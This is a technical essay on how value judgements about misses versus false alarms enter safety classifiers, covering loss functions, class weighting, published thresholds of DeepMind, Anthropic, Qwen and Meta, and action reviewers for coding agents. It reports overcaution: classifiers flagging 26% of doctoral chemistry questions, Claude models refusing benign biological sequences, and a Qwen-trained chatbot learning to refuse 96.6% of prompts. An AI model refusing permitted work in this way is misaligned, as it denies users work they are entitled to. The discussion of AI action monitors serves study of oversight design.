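Adding the weights after training gave a lower average loss in every case than including them in training. For pneumonia, the worst of the five runs with weights added after training (0.755) was better than the best run with weights in training (0.796). The ranges overlapped only for infiltration.

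Without adjustment, the plain model's predictions for pneumonia had a higher weighted loss than weighted training produced. This control rules out the explanation that the relative harm of different errors doesn't matter. It had to be taken into account at some stage, and doing so after training worked better than doing so during training.

The effect on final decisions was smaller. A score for diagnostic quality, which also gives pneumonia extra weight, rose from 0.292 to 0.309 when the weights were applied after training. For cardiomegaly and infiltration, the score did not change on average. These networks had to choose between many classes. Three of the four economists had earlier studied a version with only two answers, pneumonia or not, and found a statistically significant but economically small effect. A classifier that decides between "harmful" and "harmless" is closer to that version.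 The research did not test a safety classifier, so it can't show that applying weights later makes one safer, but it suggests that a developer who leaves them out of training probably loses little and may gain something.

### How a proper loss favours some thresholds

Squared error and cross-entropy are both strictly proper, so strict propriety is no reason to choose one over the other. They differ in how heavily they weight errors at different thresholds, and each threshold corresponds to a view about how bad a false positive is compared with a false negative.

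Schervish (1989), in *A General Method for Comparing Probability Assessors*, developed a way of comparing forecasters that covers both proper losses and simple decisions between two options. Drawing on this work, Buja and colleagues show that every proper loss is a mixture of the costs of errors at all possible thresholds. The derivation is short. Take any threshold t between 0 and 1. It is the right one for a person who gives a false alarm a cost of t and a miss a cost of 1 − t. A harmful item with score p is a miss at every threshold above p, and each of those misses costs 1 − t. Let ω(t) be the weight that the loss gives to threshold t. Adding up the costs gives:

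loss on a harmful item = ∫ₚ¹ (1 − t) ω(t) dt

A harmless item is a false alarm at every threshold below p, at a cost of t each time:

loss on a harmless item = ∫₀ᵖ t ω(t) dt

To find ω for a particular loss, look at how fast the penalty on a harmful item falls as its score rises. According to the first formula, the slope is −(1 − p)ω(p). For squared error the penalty is (1 − p)², with slope −2(1 − p), so ω is 2 at every threshold. For cross-entropy the penalty is −log p, with slope −1/p, so:

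ω(t) = 1 / (t(1 − t))

Squared error weights all thresholds evenly. Cross-entropy gives a weight of 4 to a threshold of 0.5 and about 101 to a threshold of 0.01, which is 25 times as much. It gives the same weight to 0.99, the threshold of someone who thinks a false alarm is 99 times as bad as a miss. The loss function for boosting, a method that combines many simple models, is even more uneven, with a weight at 0.01 that is 127 times its weight at 0.5. Buja and colleagues suspect that boosting succeeds despite its loss function.

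Whether an even weighting is neutral depends on what is weighted evenly. Cost ratios from 1 to 10 correspond to thresholds from 0.5 down to 0.091, and ratios from 10 to 100 to thresholds from 0.091 down to 0.0099. Squared error gives the first range about five times as much total weight as the second, while cross-entropy gives them the same total weight. A developer who wanted to treat everyone's cost ratio fairly could defend either loss, depending on whether she thought in thresholds or in ratios.

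### Two models and ten harmful items

Suppose two models give identical scores to harmless items but differ on ten harmful ones. Model A scores nine of them 0.95 and the tenth 0.001, while Model B scores all ten 0.6.

With cross-entropy, A's total loss is 9 × 0.051 + 6.908, or 7.37. B's is 10 × 0.511, or 5.11, so B is better. With squared error, A's total is 9 × 0.0025 + 0.998, or 1.02, and B's is 10 × 0.16, or 1.60, so A is better. The two losses give opposite rankings because each model does better at some thresholds:

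| Threshold | Misses by model A | Misses by model B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 1 | 10 |

Model B has one fewer miss than model A at any threshold from 0.001 to 0.6, and A has nine fewer than B from 0.6 to 0.95. Squared error ranks A higher because it gives the upper range enough weight to outweigh the lower one. But a threshold above 0.6 makes sense only for someone who thinks a false alarm is at least one and a half times as bad as a miss. Anyone who thinks a miss does more harm than a false alarm will use a threshold below 0.5 and should therefore want B, which cross-entropy ranks higher.

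If a model could learn that all ten items were harmful, it would score them all close to 1, and both losses would be close to zero. More generally, the true probabilities minimise every strictly proper loss. Given enough data and a flexible enough model, training with either loss should therefore lead to the same scores, however the loss weights the thresholds. The choice of loss matters only when the model can't learn the true probabilities and can improve its scores for some items only by worsening others.

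How often this happens with safety classifiers is an empirical question. Buja and colleagues expect the choice of loss to matter more for simple models, such as linear ones, than for flexible ones. A small probe is therefore more likely to face such trade-offs than a whole language model fine-tuned as a classifier. But a large model can't learn the true probability of a rare harm from a few examples either.

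For models that do face these trade-offs, Buja and colleagues suggest tailoring the loss to the decision. They use the family

ω(t) = t^(α−1) × (1 − t)^(β−1)

and set α/(α + β) equal to the threshold that people will use. For a threshold of 0.01, β is 99 times α. Larger values of both concentrate the weight more tightly around 0.01. When nobody knows the costs precisely, they would spread the weight over the plausible range. For a classifier that serves both the hospital and the researcher, the range would run from about 0.002 to 0.09.

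Weighting the loss toward a range of plausible cost ratios is sensible engineering, and the resulting loss is still strictly proper. But the developer has to decide whose cost ratios count as plausible before training starts, and someone whose ratio falls outside the range may get a classifier that performs badly at the threshold they need. A developer who uses plain cross-entropy to avoid this decision still gets a particular weighting of cost ratios.

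### Whether a score of 0.01 means one in a hundred

Elkan's plan also depends on calibrated scores, and the scores that matter most to cautious users are the hardest to check. Suppose 3% of items scored 0.01 are harmful. Someone who thinks a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm sets the threshold at 0.01 and allows everything just below it. She then accepts risks of nearly 3%, as if she thought a miss were only about 32 times as bad. Yet this threefold error is a gap of only two percentage points, which would barely show in the average gaps of more than ten points that Liu and colleagues found for nine guard models.

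Checking such low scores takes a lot of labelled data. If 10,000 items have scores close to 0.01 and the scores are right, about 100 will be harmful, give or take 20 by chance. Around the hospital's threshold of 0.002, it would take 50,000 items to find about 100 harmful ones.

Elkan notes that naive Bayes classifiers, which treat each feature of an item as independent evidence, usually give scores that are too close to 0 or 1 but tend to put items in the right order. He suggests trying different thresholds on labelled examples until one matches the target probability. The scores then do not need to be accurate probabilities, but the developer still needs enough harmful examples with low scores.

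When those examples are scarce, the engineer has to decide whether the evidence for calibration is good enough. By Rudner's argument, that decision depends partly on how much damage a mistake would do, so the engineer still has to make a judgement about harm even though the loss function has no weights.

### Weights that fade during training

The usual alternative is to write the relative harm of false positives and false negatives into the loss as a class weight. But in large neural networks, the weight may not have the effect the loss formula implies.

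Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained a network to distinguish photographs of cats and dogs, using 5,000 of each and class weights ranging from 256:1 to 1:256. Early in training, the weights strongly affected how many images the network called dogs. After 1,000 passes through the data, that number had no clear relationship to the weight. On average, 82% of the differently weighted models agreed about a given test image, compared with 78% of models that differed only in their random starting point. The first figure comes from majority votes over nine runs, which makes agreement more likely, but the weights still seem to have mattered very little. The effect of weighting also faded when they fine-tuned BERT, a language model, to recognise paraphrases.

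The effect of class weights fades because a large network can eventually classify every training example correctly. A weight matters when the model has to make some mistakes, because it determines which kind adds less to the loss. A model that can avoid both kinds has no trade-off to make. Theorists had already shown that when a straight boundary can separate the classes, continued training moves a linear model towards the boundary with the widest gap between them. That boundary's position depends only on where the examples lie, not on their weights. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, later formally explained why the effect of weights fades in deep networks.

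Some standard techniques partly restored the effect of class weights. One was L2 regularisation, which penalises large values of the network's parameters. Byrd and Lipton found this unsatisfactory because a class weight's influence then depends on the strength of an apparently unrelated penalty. L2 regularisation may also be unreliable. *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025) reports that it restored none of the effect when one class was much rarer than the other, as is usual with harmful content.

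Later work shows that the number of training steps matters too. Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026), in *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, trained a small network on handwritten digits, with 100 examples of each of two common digits and 10 of each of two rare ones. Without loss weights, the network could tell the common digits apart by step 40 but the rare ones only by step 183. With weights, it learned all the distinctions at a similar pace and had made balanced progress by step 70. In their simplified mathematical model, training eventually reaches the same solution with or without weights. A developer therefore gets much of the benefit of the weights by stopping early, but may lose almost all of it by continuing to train.

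Probes are a different case, because developers train only a small model on top of a large one. Stromberg, Thrampoulidis and Sankar (2025), in *Thumb on the Scale*, studied something similar, retraining only the last layer of a network. They found that weights still work there but that the right weight depends on how much data the developer has. In their theoretical model, the weight that gives both classes the same error rate is:

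ρ = r + (r − 1) × δ / (2π − δ)

Here π is the share of examples in the rare class, r is the number of common examples per rare one, and δ is the number of parameters divided by the number of examples. If a fifth of the examples are rare, r is 4. When there are far more examples than parameters, δ is close to zero and the formula gives the conventional weight of 4. With only five examples per parameter, δ is 0.2 and the weight rises to 7. The formula works only if δ is less than 2π, and otherwise no weight makes the error rates equal. If 1% of the examples are harmful, a developer therefore needs more than 50 examples per parameter.

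None of these experiments used a safety classifier, and a weight may keep much of its effect when a developer fine-tunes a guard model for only a few passes. Still, the experiments are a good argument for Elkan's plan. A reader who sees "w = 99" in a loss function can't tell from it what cost ratio the finished classifier reflects. A threshold on calibrated scores is much easier to interpret.

But long training can also damage the scores. Byrd and Lipton describe earlier findings that a network's accuracy on new data often improves, while its cross-entropy on new data gets worse, when training continues after the network has fitted all its examples. The network becomes too confident in its mistakes. A developer who adds costs after training will then need to recalibrate the scores so that a threshold of 0.01 corresponds to an actual probability of 1%.

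### Choosing which examples to label

A value judgement can also enter the training data through the choice of which examples to label. Suppose a developer filters stories written by a language model and shows a passage only if the classifier assigns a probability of at most 1% that someone in it gets hurt, which is a harm score threshold of 0.01. The developer has millions of unlabelled passages and can pay people to label a few thousand of them.

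One engineer might want labels for passages that score just under the blocking threshold of 0.01. If the classifier learns to score a violent passage 0.011 instead of 0.009, the system will block a passage it would have missed. Raising a violent passage's score from 0.5 to 1 changes nothing, because the system would block it either way. If the scores are calibrated, a passage at 0.009 is also nine times as likely to be a miss as one at 0.001, so labellers would find more mistakes per hour.

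Another engineer might prefer to label passages that score about 0.5. Each passage either describes an injury or doesn't, so she would take a score of 0.5 as a sign of the classifier's uncertainty, not of a medium amount of violence. Labels are most informative where the classifier is least certain, and training on them could improve its scores everywhere, including near 0.01.

The two engineers disagree about how classifiers learn, and an experiment could settle the question for a particular model. Neither has to judge how bad an injury is. But the first engineer's plan uses the threshold to choose the training data, and the threshold came from a judgement about how bad each kind of error is. A customer who later wants a threshold of 0.5 will get a classifier whose developer spent the labelling budget on a different part of the scale. Even if the loss is plain cross-entropy throughout, the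 effect is much like tailoring the loss to a threshold of 0.01.

### One score for many harms

The threshold can account for the whole judgement about costs only if a single cost ratio is enough. It isn't enough for a customer who would allow a possible insult but block an equally probable request for a nerve agent. To serve that customer, the developer would have to train the classifier to report a separate probability for each kind of harm. Customers could then multiply each probability by their own weight, just as Autor and colleagues adjusted their predictions for pneumonia.

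Whoever chooses the list of harms decides which judgements customers can make later. If the classifier has one output for "dangerous advice", a customer who worries about suicide but not about tax evasion cannot give them different weights. A longer list gives customers more freedom, but leaves fewer training examples for each harm and makes the probabilities for rare harms less reliable.

If the weighing of missed harms against false alarms is left to the threshold, two developers who weigh them very differently have no reason to train different models, provided the model is flexible and data is plentiful. Much of their dispute then no longer concerns the loss function. Training still depends on the choice of labels, the list of harms and, for models that cannot learn the true probabilities, the thresholds at which accuracy matters most. Where labels record differences of opinion, a calibrated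 score is only the share of raters who object, so choosing a threshold later does not settle whose objections should count.

Leaving values to the threshold only moves the cost ratio out of the loss function and into the threshold. A classifier that outputs probabilities blocks nothing until someone sets a threshold, and a developer who supplies a default sets the threshold for every customer who keeps it.

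## What developers' published thresholds imply about costs

Google DeepMind published enough about its probe for cyberattack requests for readers to estimate the cost ratio its threshold implies. Kramár and colleagues trained the probe on 3,175 examples, about 62% of them attacks. Real traffic surely contains a far smaller share, so a raw score of 0.5 does not mean an even chance of an attack. They did not need calibrated scores, however, because they chose the threshold with the lowest weighted error on a separate validation set of labelled examples.

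To calculate the weighted error, the developers multiplied miss rates by 5, false-alarm rates on harmless security questions by 2 and false-alarm rates on ordinary traffic by 50. They explain that the probe should almost never flag an ordinary request but can occasionally flag a harmless security question. Another reason they give is that "true negatives are very rare", presumably meaning that attacks are rare.

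Only two of the three weights affect the threshold. According to the paper's list of datasets, the validation set includes short ordinary requests and short attacks but no security questions. The chosen threshold is therefore the one that minimises:

5 × miss rate + 50 × false-alarm rate on ordinary traffic

The weight of 2 matters only in the final test, where the researchers used the same weighted error to compare classifiers.

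### From weights to a cost ratio

The weight on the false-alarm rate is ten times the weight on the miss rate. Attacks are much rarer than ordinary requests, so one missed attack changes the miss rate far more than one false alarm changes the false-alarm rate. The weights therefore don't imply that a single false alarm is ten times as bad as a single miss.

Suppose the system receives N requests and a share b of them are attacks. One extra miss raises the miss rate by 1/(bN), which adds 5/(bN) to the weighted error. One extra false alarm adds 50/((1 − b)N). Dividing the first by the second gives the number of false alarms that count as much as one miss:

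cost ratio = (5/50) × (1 − b)/b

The paper gives no figure for b, so any cost ratio calculated this way depends on an assumed value. The table shows the ratio for three such values, using both the published weight of 5 and the weight of 1 that the researchers used earlier.

| Assumed share of attacks | Cost ratio with a miss weight of 1 | Cost ratio with a miss weight of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 2 | 10 |
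| 1 in 1,000 | 20 | 100 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 200 | 1,000 |

The lower rows are probably closer to reality. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, assume that harmful inputs make up a negligible share of production traffic. At one attack in 10,000 requests, DeepMind's weights imply that a miss is about 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm, which corresponds to blocking any request with more than a 0.1% chance of being an attack. The weights would make a false alarm ten times as bad as a miss only if half of all requests were attacks.

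The implied ratio also depends on how common attacks are in the traffic. If they became ten times as common, the ratio would fall from 1,000 to 100, even though each missed attack would do as much damage as before. To keep the ratio at 1,000, the researchers would have to raise the weight on misses from 5 to 50.

### Why the weight on misses rose

Kramár and colleagues disclose that they changed the weight on misses once, from 1 to 5, because the lower weight seemed to produce few false alarms but extremely high miss rates. They publish results for both. These are the error rates of the probe design that they chose for further experiments:

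| Error rate | Miss weight of 1 | Miss weight of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms on short ordinary requests | 0.21% | 0.7% |
| False alarms on very long ordinary requests | 0.37% | 1.23% |
| False alarms on short security questions | 2.01% | 6.71% |
| Misses on short attacks | 16.71% | 8.58% |
| Misses on very long attacks | 9.96% | 3.03% |

In a million short requests that include 100 attacks, the higher weight would prevent about eight misses and cause about 4,900 more false alarms, or roughly 600 for each miss prevented. This fits the table of cost ratios. The higher weight is worth using at a ratio of 1,000 but not at 200. The comparison is imprecise because the researchers trained each design from 100 random starting points and kept the run with the lowest weighted error on the validation set, so the two columns may come from different runs.

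Calling a miss rate "extremely high" is a judgement about harm as well as a description. A 17% miss rate might be tolerable in a filter for rude jokes. The researchers looked at the errors that one set of weights produced, found them unacceptable and tried another. This is a sensible method, since most people can judge a list of likely errors more easily than an abstract number, but the change made each miss count five times as much as before. During an automated search for better probe designs, they had used a third set, which weighted false alarms on ordinary traffic at 200 and misses at 4.

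The ranking of classifiers also depends on the weights. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a general language model prompted to give a verdict directly, has no threshold to adjust, so it made the same errors under both sets of weights. It had the lowest weighted test error when misses had a weight of 5, but seven other classifiers did better when the weight was 1. The classifier that ranked third with a weight of 1 missed 92% of the attacks in very long requests.

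### Whose false alarms count

DeepMind's harmless security questions include requests to explain past break-ins or check code for vulnerabilities, and questions from people learning on educational platforms. At the published weights, the chosen probe flagged 6.71% of the short security questions, nearly ten times its rate for short ordinary requests. The percentages imply that the probe flagged ten of only about 149 questions in this test set, so the exact rate is uncertain. Security learners and defenders almost certainly get more false alarms than other users, because their questions resemble attacks.

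The test score gives the false-alarm rate on security questions one twenty-fifth the weight of the rate on ordinary traffic. How much a single learner's false alarm counts depends, as with misses, on how common security questions are. If they are as common as ordinary requests, a false alarm on a security question counts one twenty-fifth as much as one on an ordinary request. If there is one security question for every 25 ordinary requests, the two count equally, and if there is one for every 1,000, the false alarm on a security question counts 40 times as much. A low weight on a small group's error rate therefore doesn't prove that the developer cares less about each member of the group.

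The choice of threshold is harder to defend on those grounds. The validation set contained no security questions, and its ordinary requests included no coding, which the researchers reserved for the final test to see how the probe handled unfamiliar material. That is good scientific practice, but it means they set the threshold without counting false alarms on requests from programmers or security students. A developer who included such requests in the validation set might well have chosen a higher threshold.

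The weight of 2 on security questions had a large effect on the ranking of classifiers. Gemini 2.5 Flash, which ranked first, flagged 14% of the short security questions and 20% of the longer security conversations. It would have ranked eleventh out of sixteen if security questions had carried the same weight as ordinary traffic, 50.

An average refusal rate can hide much higher rates for some kinds of request, as Anthropic's figures show. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes classifiers that screen Claude's inputs and outputs for help with chemical weapons and similar dangers. The classifiers increased refusals on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points. They wrongly flagged 1.5% of chemistry questions from MMLU, a broad collection of exam questions, and 26% of those from GPQA, which are at doctoral level. If one request in 10,000 resembled a GPQA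 chemistry question, those false alarms would add only 0.0026 percentage points to the average. A research chemist could therefore find the system nearly unusable with no visible effect on the published average, although exam questions may not resemble what chemists usually ask.

People who work on defence can face the same problem. *BioFirewall* (2026) asked models to screen 200 biological sequences, of which 100 were stand-ins for toxins and 100 were benign. Claude Sonnet 5 refused to assess 37 of the benign sequences and Claude Opus 4.8 refused 18, while the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 refused none. The test covered whole systems, so separate classifiers may not have caused these refusals. Refusing to assess a toxin is also a failure when the user is trying to detect toxins.

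### What other developers disclose

Anthropic has published more refusal rates than costs. *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that a later system refused 0.05% of harmless queries during a month of traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, an 87% drop from the first system's 0.38%. The earlier figure was uncertain because, according to *Constitutional Classifiers*, the increase in refusals was not statistically significant in a random sample of 5,000 conversations, where 0.38% amounts to 19.

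Nobody can recover a cost ratio from a refusal rate alone. Suppose a developer could catch ten more attacks by accepting 1,000 more false alarms. Declining would imply that it thinks a miss is less than 100 times as bad as a false alarm, and accepting would imply more than 100 times as bad. To infer the ratio, an outsider needs to know which options the developer rejected, but a refusal rate only reflects the one it chose. Kramár and colleagues made such an inference possible by publishing results for two sets of weights. Sharma and colleagues omit some details of their system for security reasons. Security is a fair reason to withhold a threshold, but less clearly a reason to withhold the cost ratio behind it.

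Alibaba's Qwen team left the choice to customers, who can run Qwen3Guard in strict or loose mode. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* gives F1 scores for both modes, but F1 combines misses and false alarms into one number, so it does not show how many extra false alarms a customer must accept to avoid a miss. *OpenGuardrails* (2025), which presents a competing system, points out that Qwen3Guard provides no probability score. OpenGuardrails calculates the probability that an item is unsafe and lets customers set any threshold from 0 to 1. The hospital and the security researcher could set different thresholds, provided the probabilities were calibrated. With Qwen3Guard, they would have to guess which mode was closer to their view.

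The Qwen team published explicit penalties when it used Qwen3Guard to train a chatbot. In one version, the chatbot earned a point for each answer that the classifier labelled safe, with no penalty for refusing. It learned to refuse 96.6% of test prompts. About nine in ten of those prompts were harmful, but the team still regarded the result as a failure. In another version, an unsafe answer scored −10 or lower, a refusal scored −5 or lower, and any other answer received a score for helpfulness. The refusal rate fell to 5.3%. If a good answer scored 5, a refusal at −5 would be 10 points worse and an unsafe answer at −10 would be 15 points worse, or one and a half times as bad. These penalties concern how a chatbot should handle harmful requests, so they are little help in estimating how bad it is to block a harmless one.

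### Meta's higher bar for removing posts

In January 2025, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced that its content filters for Facebook and Instagram would need "much higher confidence before taking down content". These filters judge users' posts rather than an AI system's inputs or outputs. Zuckerberg called the change a trade-off in which Meta would catch "less bad stuff" but make fewer wrongful removals. He did not state the old or new threshold.

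Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) states that enforcement mistakes in the United States had halved since the announcement, while violating content remained about as rare as before in most problem areas. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* puts the reduction in weekly mistakes at more than 75%. However, according to Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes*, the prevalence of violent and graphic content on Facebook rose from 0.06–0.07% to about 0.09%. Meta attributed the rise partly to people sharing more such content and partly to its own efforts to make fewer mistakes.

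These figures can't show how many false alarms Meta would accept to avoid one miss. Meta measures prevalence by views of violating content but mistakes by the number of items wrongly removed, and its early reports gave only the percentage by which mistakes had fallen. It had also made several changes at once, including raising the confidence threshold and no longer using automatic filters to look for less serious violations unless someone reported them. Removing less content tends to reduce wrongful removals, and SMEX, a digital-rights organisation, argues that mistakes fell partly because Meta was looking for fewer violations.

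Meta's later *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* estimates that about one in ten removals was a mistake. Meta uses different rules for different violations and also relies on human reviewers, but if a calibrated filter made every Facebook removal at a single threshold, that threshold could be no higher than about 0.9, because posts above it must on average be at least as likely to break the rules as a post exactly at it. This would imply that Meta considers a wrongful removal at most nine times as bad as a miss. The bound is loose, since Meta could also consider a miss much worse than a wrongful removal.

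The number of errors can change even when the threshold does not. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* describes a bug in late 2025 that briefly more than doubled the number of false positives. Meta's view of the harm of a wrongful removal had not changed, so an outsider who inferred its values from its errors during that period would have been wrong.

The disagreement over Meta's decision was largely about values. FIRE, an American free-speech group, welcomed the change because automated flagging inevitably produces false positives. An opinion piece published by UNIS Vienna, a United Nations information service, predicted more abuse of refugees, migrants and LGBTIQ+ people, among others. Both appealed to free expression, but FIRE focused on people whose posts are removed by a filter, while the opinion piece focused on people harmed by abuse. Someone could accept both predictions and still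 not know whether the new threshold was better.

### Whether practical reasons make the weights technical

Developers might object that a weight or threshold may reflect how many refusals users will tolerate, how many items reviewers can check or how rare attacks are, rather than a ranking of harms. These are factual matters that an engineer would be wrong to ignore.

The right weights for a classifier's two error rates depend on how rare attacks are and on how much worse a miss is than a false alarm, which is a judgement about harm that rarity can't settle. Suppose an engineer knows that one request in 10,000 is an attack. If she thinks a miss is 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm, she should give the miss rate a weight of about 5 and the false-alarm rate a weight of about 50. A colleague who accepts the same figure for attacks but thinks a miss is only 100 times as bad should use about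 0.5 and 50.

User tolerance can seem more like a hard limit. Sharma and colleagues list a low false-alarm rate as one condition for practical deployment, because frequent refusals frustrate legitimate users. Cunningham and colleagues, who studied versions of the same kind of classifier that use less compute, likewise say that performance at low false-alarm rates determines whether a classifier is suitable for production, and they compared classifiers at rates from 0.1% to 10%. False alarms could even increase overall harm if users leave a protected chatbot for an unprotected one, and a company could test whether this happens.

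But users' tolerance for refusals is evidence only about the harm of wrongly blocking requests. The victims of a cyberattack may never have used the chatbot, so data on its users won't measure the harm they suffer when the classifier misses a dangerous request. Even if a company found that 2% of its customers leave when the refusal rate doubles, its managers could still disagree about whether preventing one more attack on a hospital is worth losing those customers. Counting departures also gives little weight to small groups, since the total might barely change if every research chemist left.

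Limited review capacity can determine a threshold without any cost ratio, at least for a while. If reviewers can check 1,000 items a day and all misses are equally bad, a developer who wants to catch as many harmful items as possible should send them the 1,000 most likely to be harmful. The hospital and the researcher would agree on that list. *SIRF* (2026) describes a working system for controlling risky content that sets its cutoffs in a related way, by position within a distribution of scores. One cutoff is the 99th percentile of scores in its highest-risk class, and the system automatically escalates about 10% of the items an earlier filter caught. The paper withholds the exact thresholds for compliance reasons. Even a published percentile would not yield a cost ratio, since an item at the 99th percentile could have a 60% or a 99.9% chance of being harmful.

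The limit on how many items can be reviewed depends on how many reviewers the company decides to hire. Suppose a review costs $5 and the first item left unchecked has a 0.2% chance of being an attack. Checking items like it would cost about $2,500 for each attack found. A company that could afford more reviewers but chooses not to hire them is treating preventing an attack as worth less than that. The engineer receives the limit as a technical constraint, but whoever sets the budget has to weigh the harm of a missed attack against other uses of the money.

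The rest of the system also affects how much damage an error does. The Qwen team suggests that some test sets allow borderline prompts on the assumption that the chatbot will answer them safely, while others are meant to stop them at the start. Missing a harmful prompt does less damage if the chatbot then gives a safe answer. In Anthropic's later system, a probe that needs little computing power screens every exchange and sends suspicious ones to a stronger classifier. A false alarm from the probe also does less damage, because it uses some computing time but does not immediately cause a refusal. An engineer can therefore lower the probe's threshold for a technical reason that the hospital and the researcher would both accept.

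The researcher and the hospital would disagree again at the second stage, where the system either refuses or answers. A better classifier can reduce refusals without increasing misses, reduce misses without increasing refusals, or reduce both by smaller amounts. Sharma and colleagues' first system added 23.7% to computing costs, compared with about 1% for the later one, and almost everyone can welcome that saving. The researcher would probably use the gain in accuracy to reduce refusals, as Anthropic did in part, while the hospital might have preferred to keep the refusal rate at 0.38% and catch more attacks.

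## Classifiers that judge actions: costs that vary with the case

Google DeepMind weights every missed cyberattack request equally, whether the user wants to deface a website or shut down a hospital. Equal weighting suits classifiers that judge actions even less, because the same command can be harmless in one case and do serious damage in another. A coding agent routinely uploads code to its team's private repository, but the same upload to a public repository is a leak, so Anthropic now has its classifier check the destination first. Similarly, cancelling a computing job is fine if it belongs to the user but not if it's a colleague's.

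Varshney and Alemzadeh pointed out in 2016 that the harm an error does to people may depend on the case as well as on the prediction and the label. For example, a spam filter does more harm by hiding an important email than by hiding a newsletter. In *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021), Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues build on this idea and write the expected harm as E[L(X; h(X); Y)], where the loss L depends on the situation X as well as the prediction h(X) and the correct answer Y.

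### A cost for each action

An example-dependent cost, c(x), is the cost of an error on one particular item, x. It can differ between two items with the same label. Let c_FN(x) be the cost of wrongly allowing action x and c_FP(x) the cost of wrongly blocking it. Let y be 1 if the action is harmful and 0 otherwise, and let d(x) be 1 if the system blocks the action and 0 if it allows it. The expected loss is:

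E[ y (1 − d(x)) c_FN(x) + (1 − y) d(x) c_FP(x) ]

As with a single cost ratio, blocking an action is cheaper when p(x), its probability of being harmful, is above

t(x) = c_FP(x) / (c_FP(x) + c_FN(x))

This is the usual threshold formula, except that each action has its own threshold. *Cost-Sensitive Support Vector Machines* (2012) credits the idea to a 2001 paper by Zadrozny and Elkan. A developer can also use the costs in training by multiplying each example's loss by that example's cost, which works like a class weight that varies by example.

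### Deleting a folder

Suppose a user asks a coding agent to tidy up a project, and the agent is about to delete a folder of old test results. The deletion is harmful if the user still needs the folder, which has a probability of 1%. If the system blocks a deletion that the user wanted, the agent has to ask, which costs the user one minute. If it allows a deletion that the user did not want, the cost depends on whether there is a backup:

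- With a backup, restoring the folder takes 19 minutes, so the threshold is 1/(1 + 19), or 0.05.
- Without one, repeating the tests takes 40 hours, or 2,400 minutes, so the threshold is 1/(1 + 2,400), or about 0.0004.

The system should therefore allow the deletion if there is a backup and block it if there isn't. With a backup, the user loses an average of 0.19 minutes if the system allows the deletion and 0.99 minutes if it blocks it. Without a backup, the user loses an average of 24 minutes if the system allows it. If the system used a single threshold for both cases, it would allow both deletions at 0.05 and interrupt the user both times at 0.0004.

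The two thresholds differ over whether the backup works, which engineers could settle by testing it, without discussing anyone's values. If there is a 5% chance that the backup doesn't work, the expected cost of a wrong deletion is 0.95 × 19 + 0.05 × 2,400, or about 138 minutes. The threshold then falls to 0.007, and the system should block the deletion.

Claude Code's default rules make a similar distinction in words. According to an excerpt published by the programmer Simon Willison, they let the agent delete local files within the project, but this permission does not cover irreversible destruction of files that already existed.

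The calculation works only if the classifier's estimate of p(x) does not already include the costs, and language models may not keep the two apart. *When Policies Change Probabilities* (Vaughan, 2026) describes an experiment by Kudum and colleagues in which language models reviewed code changes. Telling the models how costly an error would be shifted their stated probabilities of failure by up to 9.6 percentage points, even though the code and the evidence were the same. An upward shift of that size would raise the estimate for the backed-up folder from 1% to over 10%, enough to block its deletion. The costs would then count twice, once in the probability and once in the threshold.

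### Whose losses count

Suppose instead that the backed-up folder is on a company's server and contains files for a page where customers book appointments. Restoring it still takes the user 19 minutes. In the meantime, colleagues lose 180 minutes between them and customers lose 1,800. The threshold depends on whose time the developer counts:

| Whose losses count | Cost of a wrong deletion | Threshold |
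|---|---|---|
| The user's | 19 minutes | 0.05 |
| The user's and the company's | 199 minutes | 0.005 |
| The user's, the company's and the customers' | 1,999 minutes | 0.0005 |

If there is a 1% chance that someone still needs the folder, the system should allow the deletion only if the user's time is all that counts. If the chance is 0.2%, it should allow the deletion unless the customers' time counts too. People who agree on how many minutes each group would lose can still disagree about the threshold because they disagree about whose time should count.

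Counting more people does not always make a system more cautious. If the agent is deleting the folder because a full disk has stopped the booking page from working, blocking a harmless deletion also delays the customers. If that delay meant a false alarm lost people 1,999 minutes in total, the same as a missed harmful deletion, the threshold would be 0.5. Adding up the minutes is also a choice, since it treats a minute of a customer's time as equal to a minute of the user's.

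Varshney and Alemzadeh found a conflict of this kind when they studied loans for solar panels in rural India. Using applicants' surnames made the predictions a couple of percentage points more accurate, which helps the lender. But it also made the decisions less fair, because surnames there strongly indicate religion and caste. Varshney and Alemzadeh considered this unfairness the true cost from society's perspective.

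Developers of coding agents mostly describe harm to their customers. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that OpenAI built for its coding agent, Codex. The system is meant to block actions that could cause serious or irreversible harm "to the user or organization". Anthropic reserves the highest grade on its severity scale for irreversible harm to a whole company. Rules against leaking data also protect outsiders, because a company's files may contain its customers' records. But an agent that floods a stranger's website with requests could do a lot of damage without harming its own user.

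Companies also have more say than individual users, and people outside the company have no settings to change. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, companies and users can both write their own policy for the reviewer, but the company's takes precedence. A user can approve a blocked action for one retry, but the reviewer may still refuse it. Anthropic similarly lets companies add actions that its classifier must block even when a user asks for them.

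### Near misses and collisions in robot navigation

*Adaptive Cost-Sensitive Machine Learning for Autonomous Robot Navigation Failure Prediction* (Ferzana, 2026) assigned explicit costs to a robot's failures. The classifiers had to predict whether a simulated robot would fail within about five seconds as it crossed a 20-metre-square arena with eight obstacles. Straying more than 3 metres from the direct route had a cost of 1, coming within 0.8 metres of an obstacle had a cost of 5, and hitting one had a cost of 25.

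These costs entered training as a weight on each example:

w = 1 + 2c

An uneventful example therefore had a weight of 1, a detour 3, a near miss 11 and a collision 51. In a second version, the cost also rose with the robot's speed, its closeness to obstacles and the unreliability of its sensors. The multiplier on the cost started at 1.5 instead of 2 and rose with closeness and sensor unreliability, but not with speed. Before rescaling, a near miss could have a weight from 8.5 to 121.

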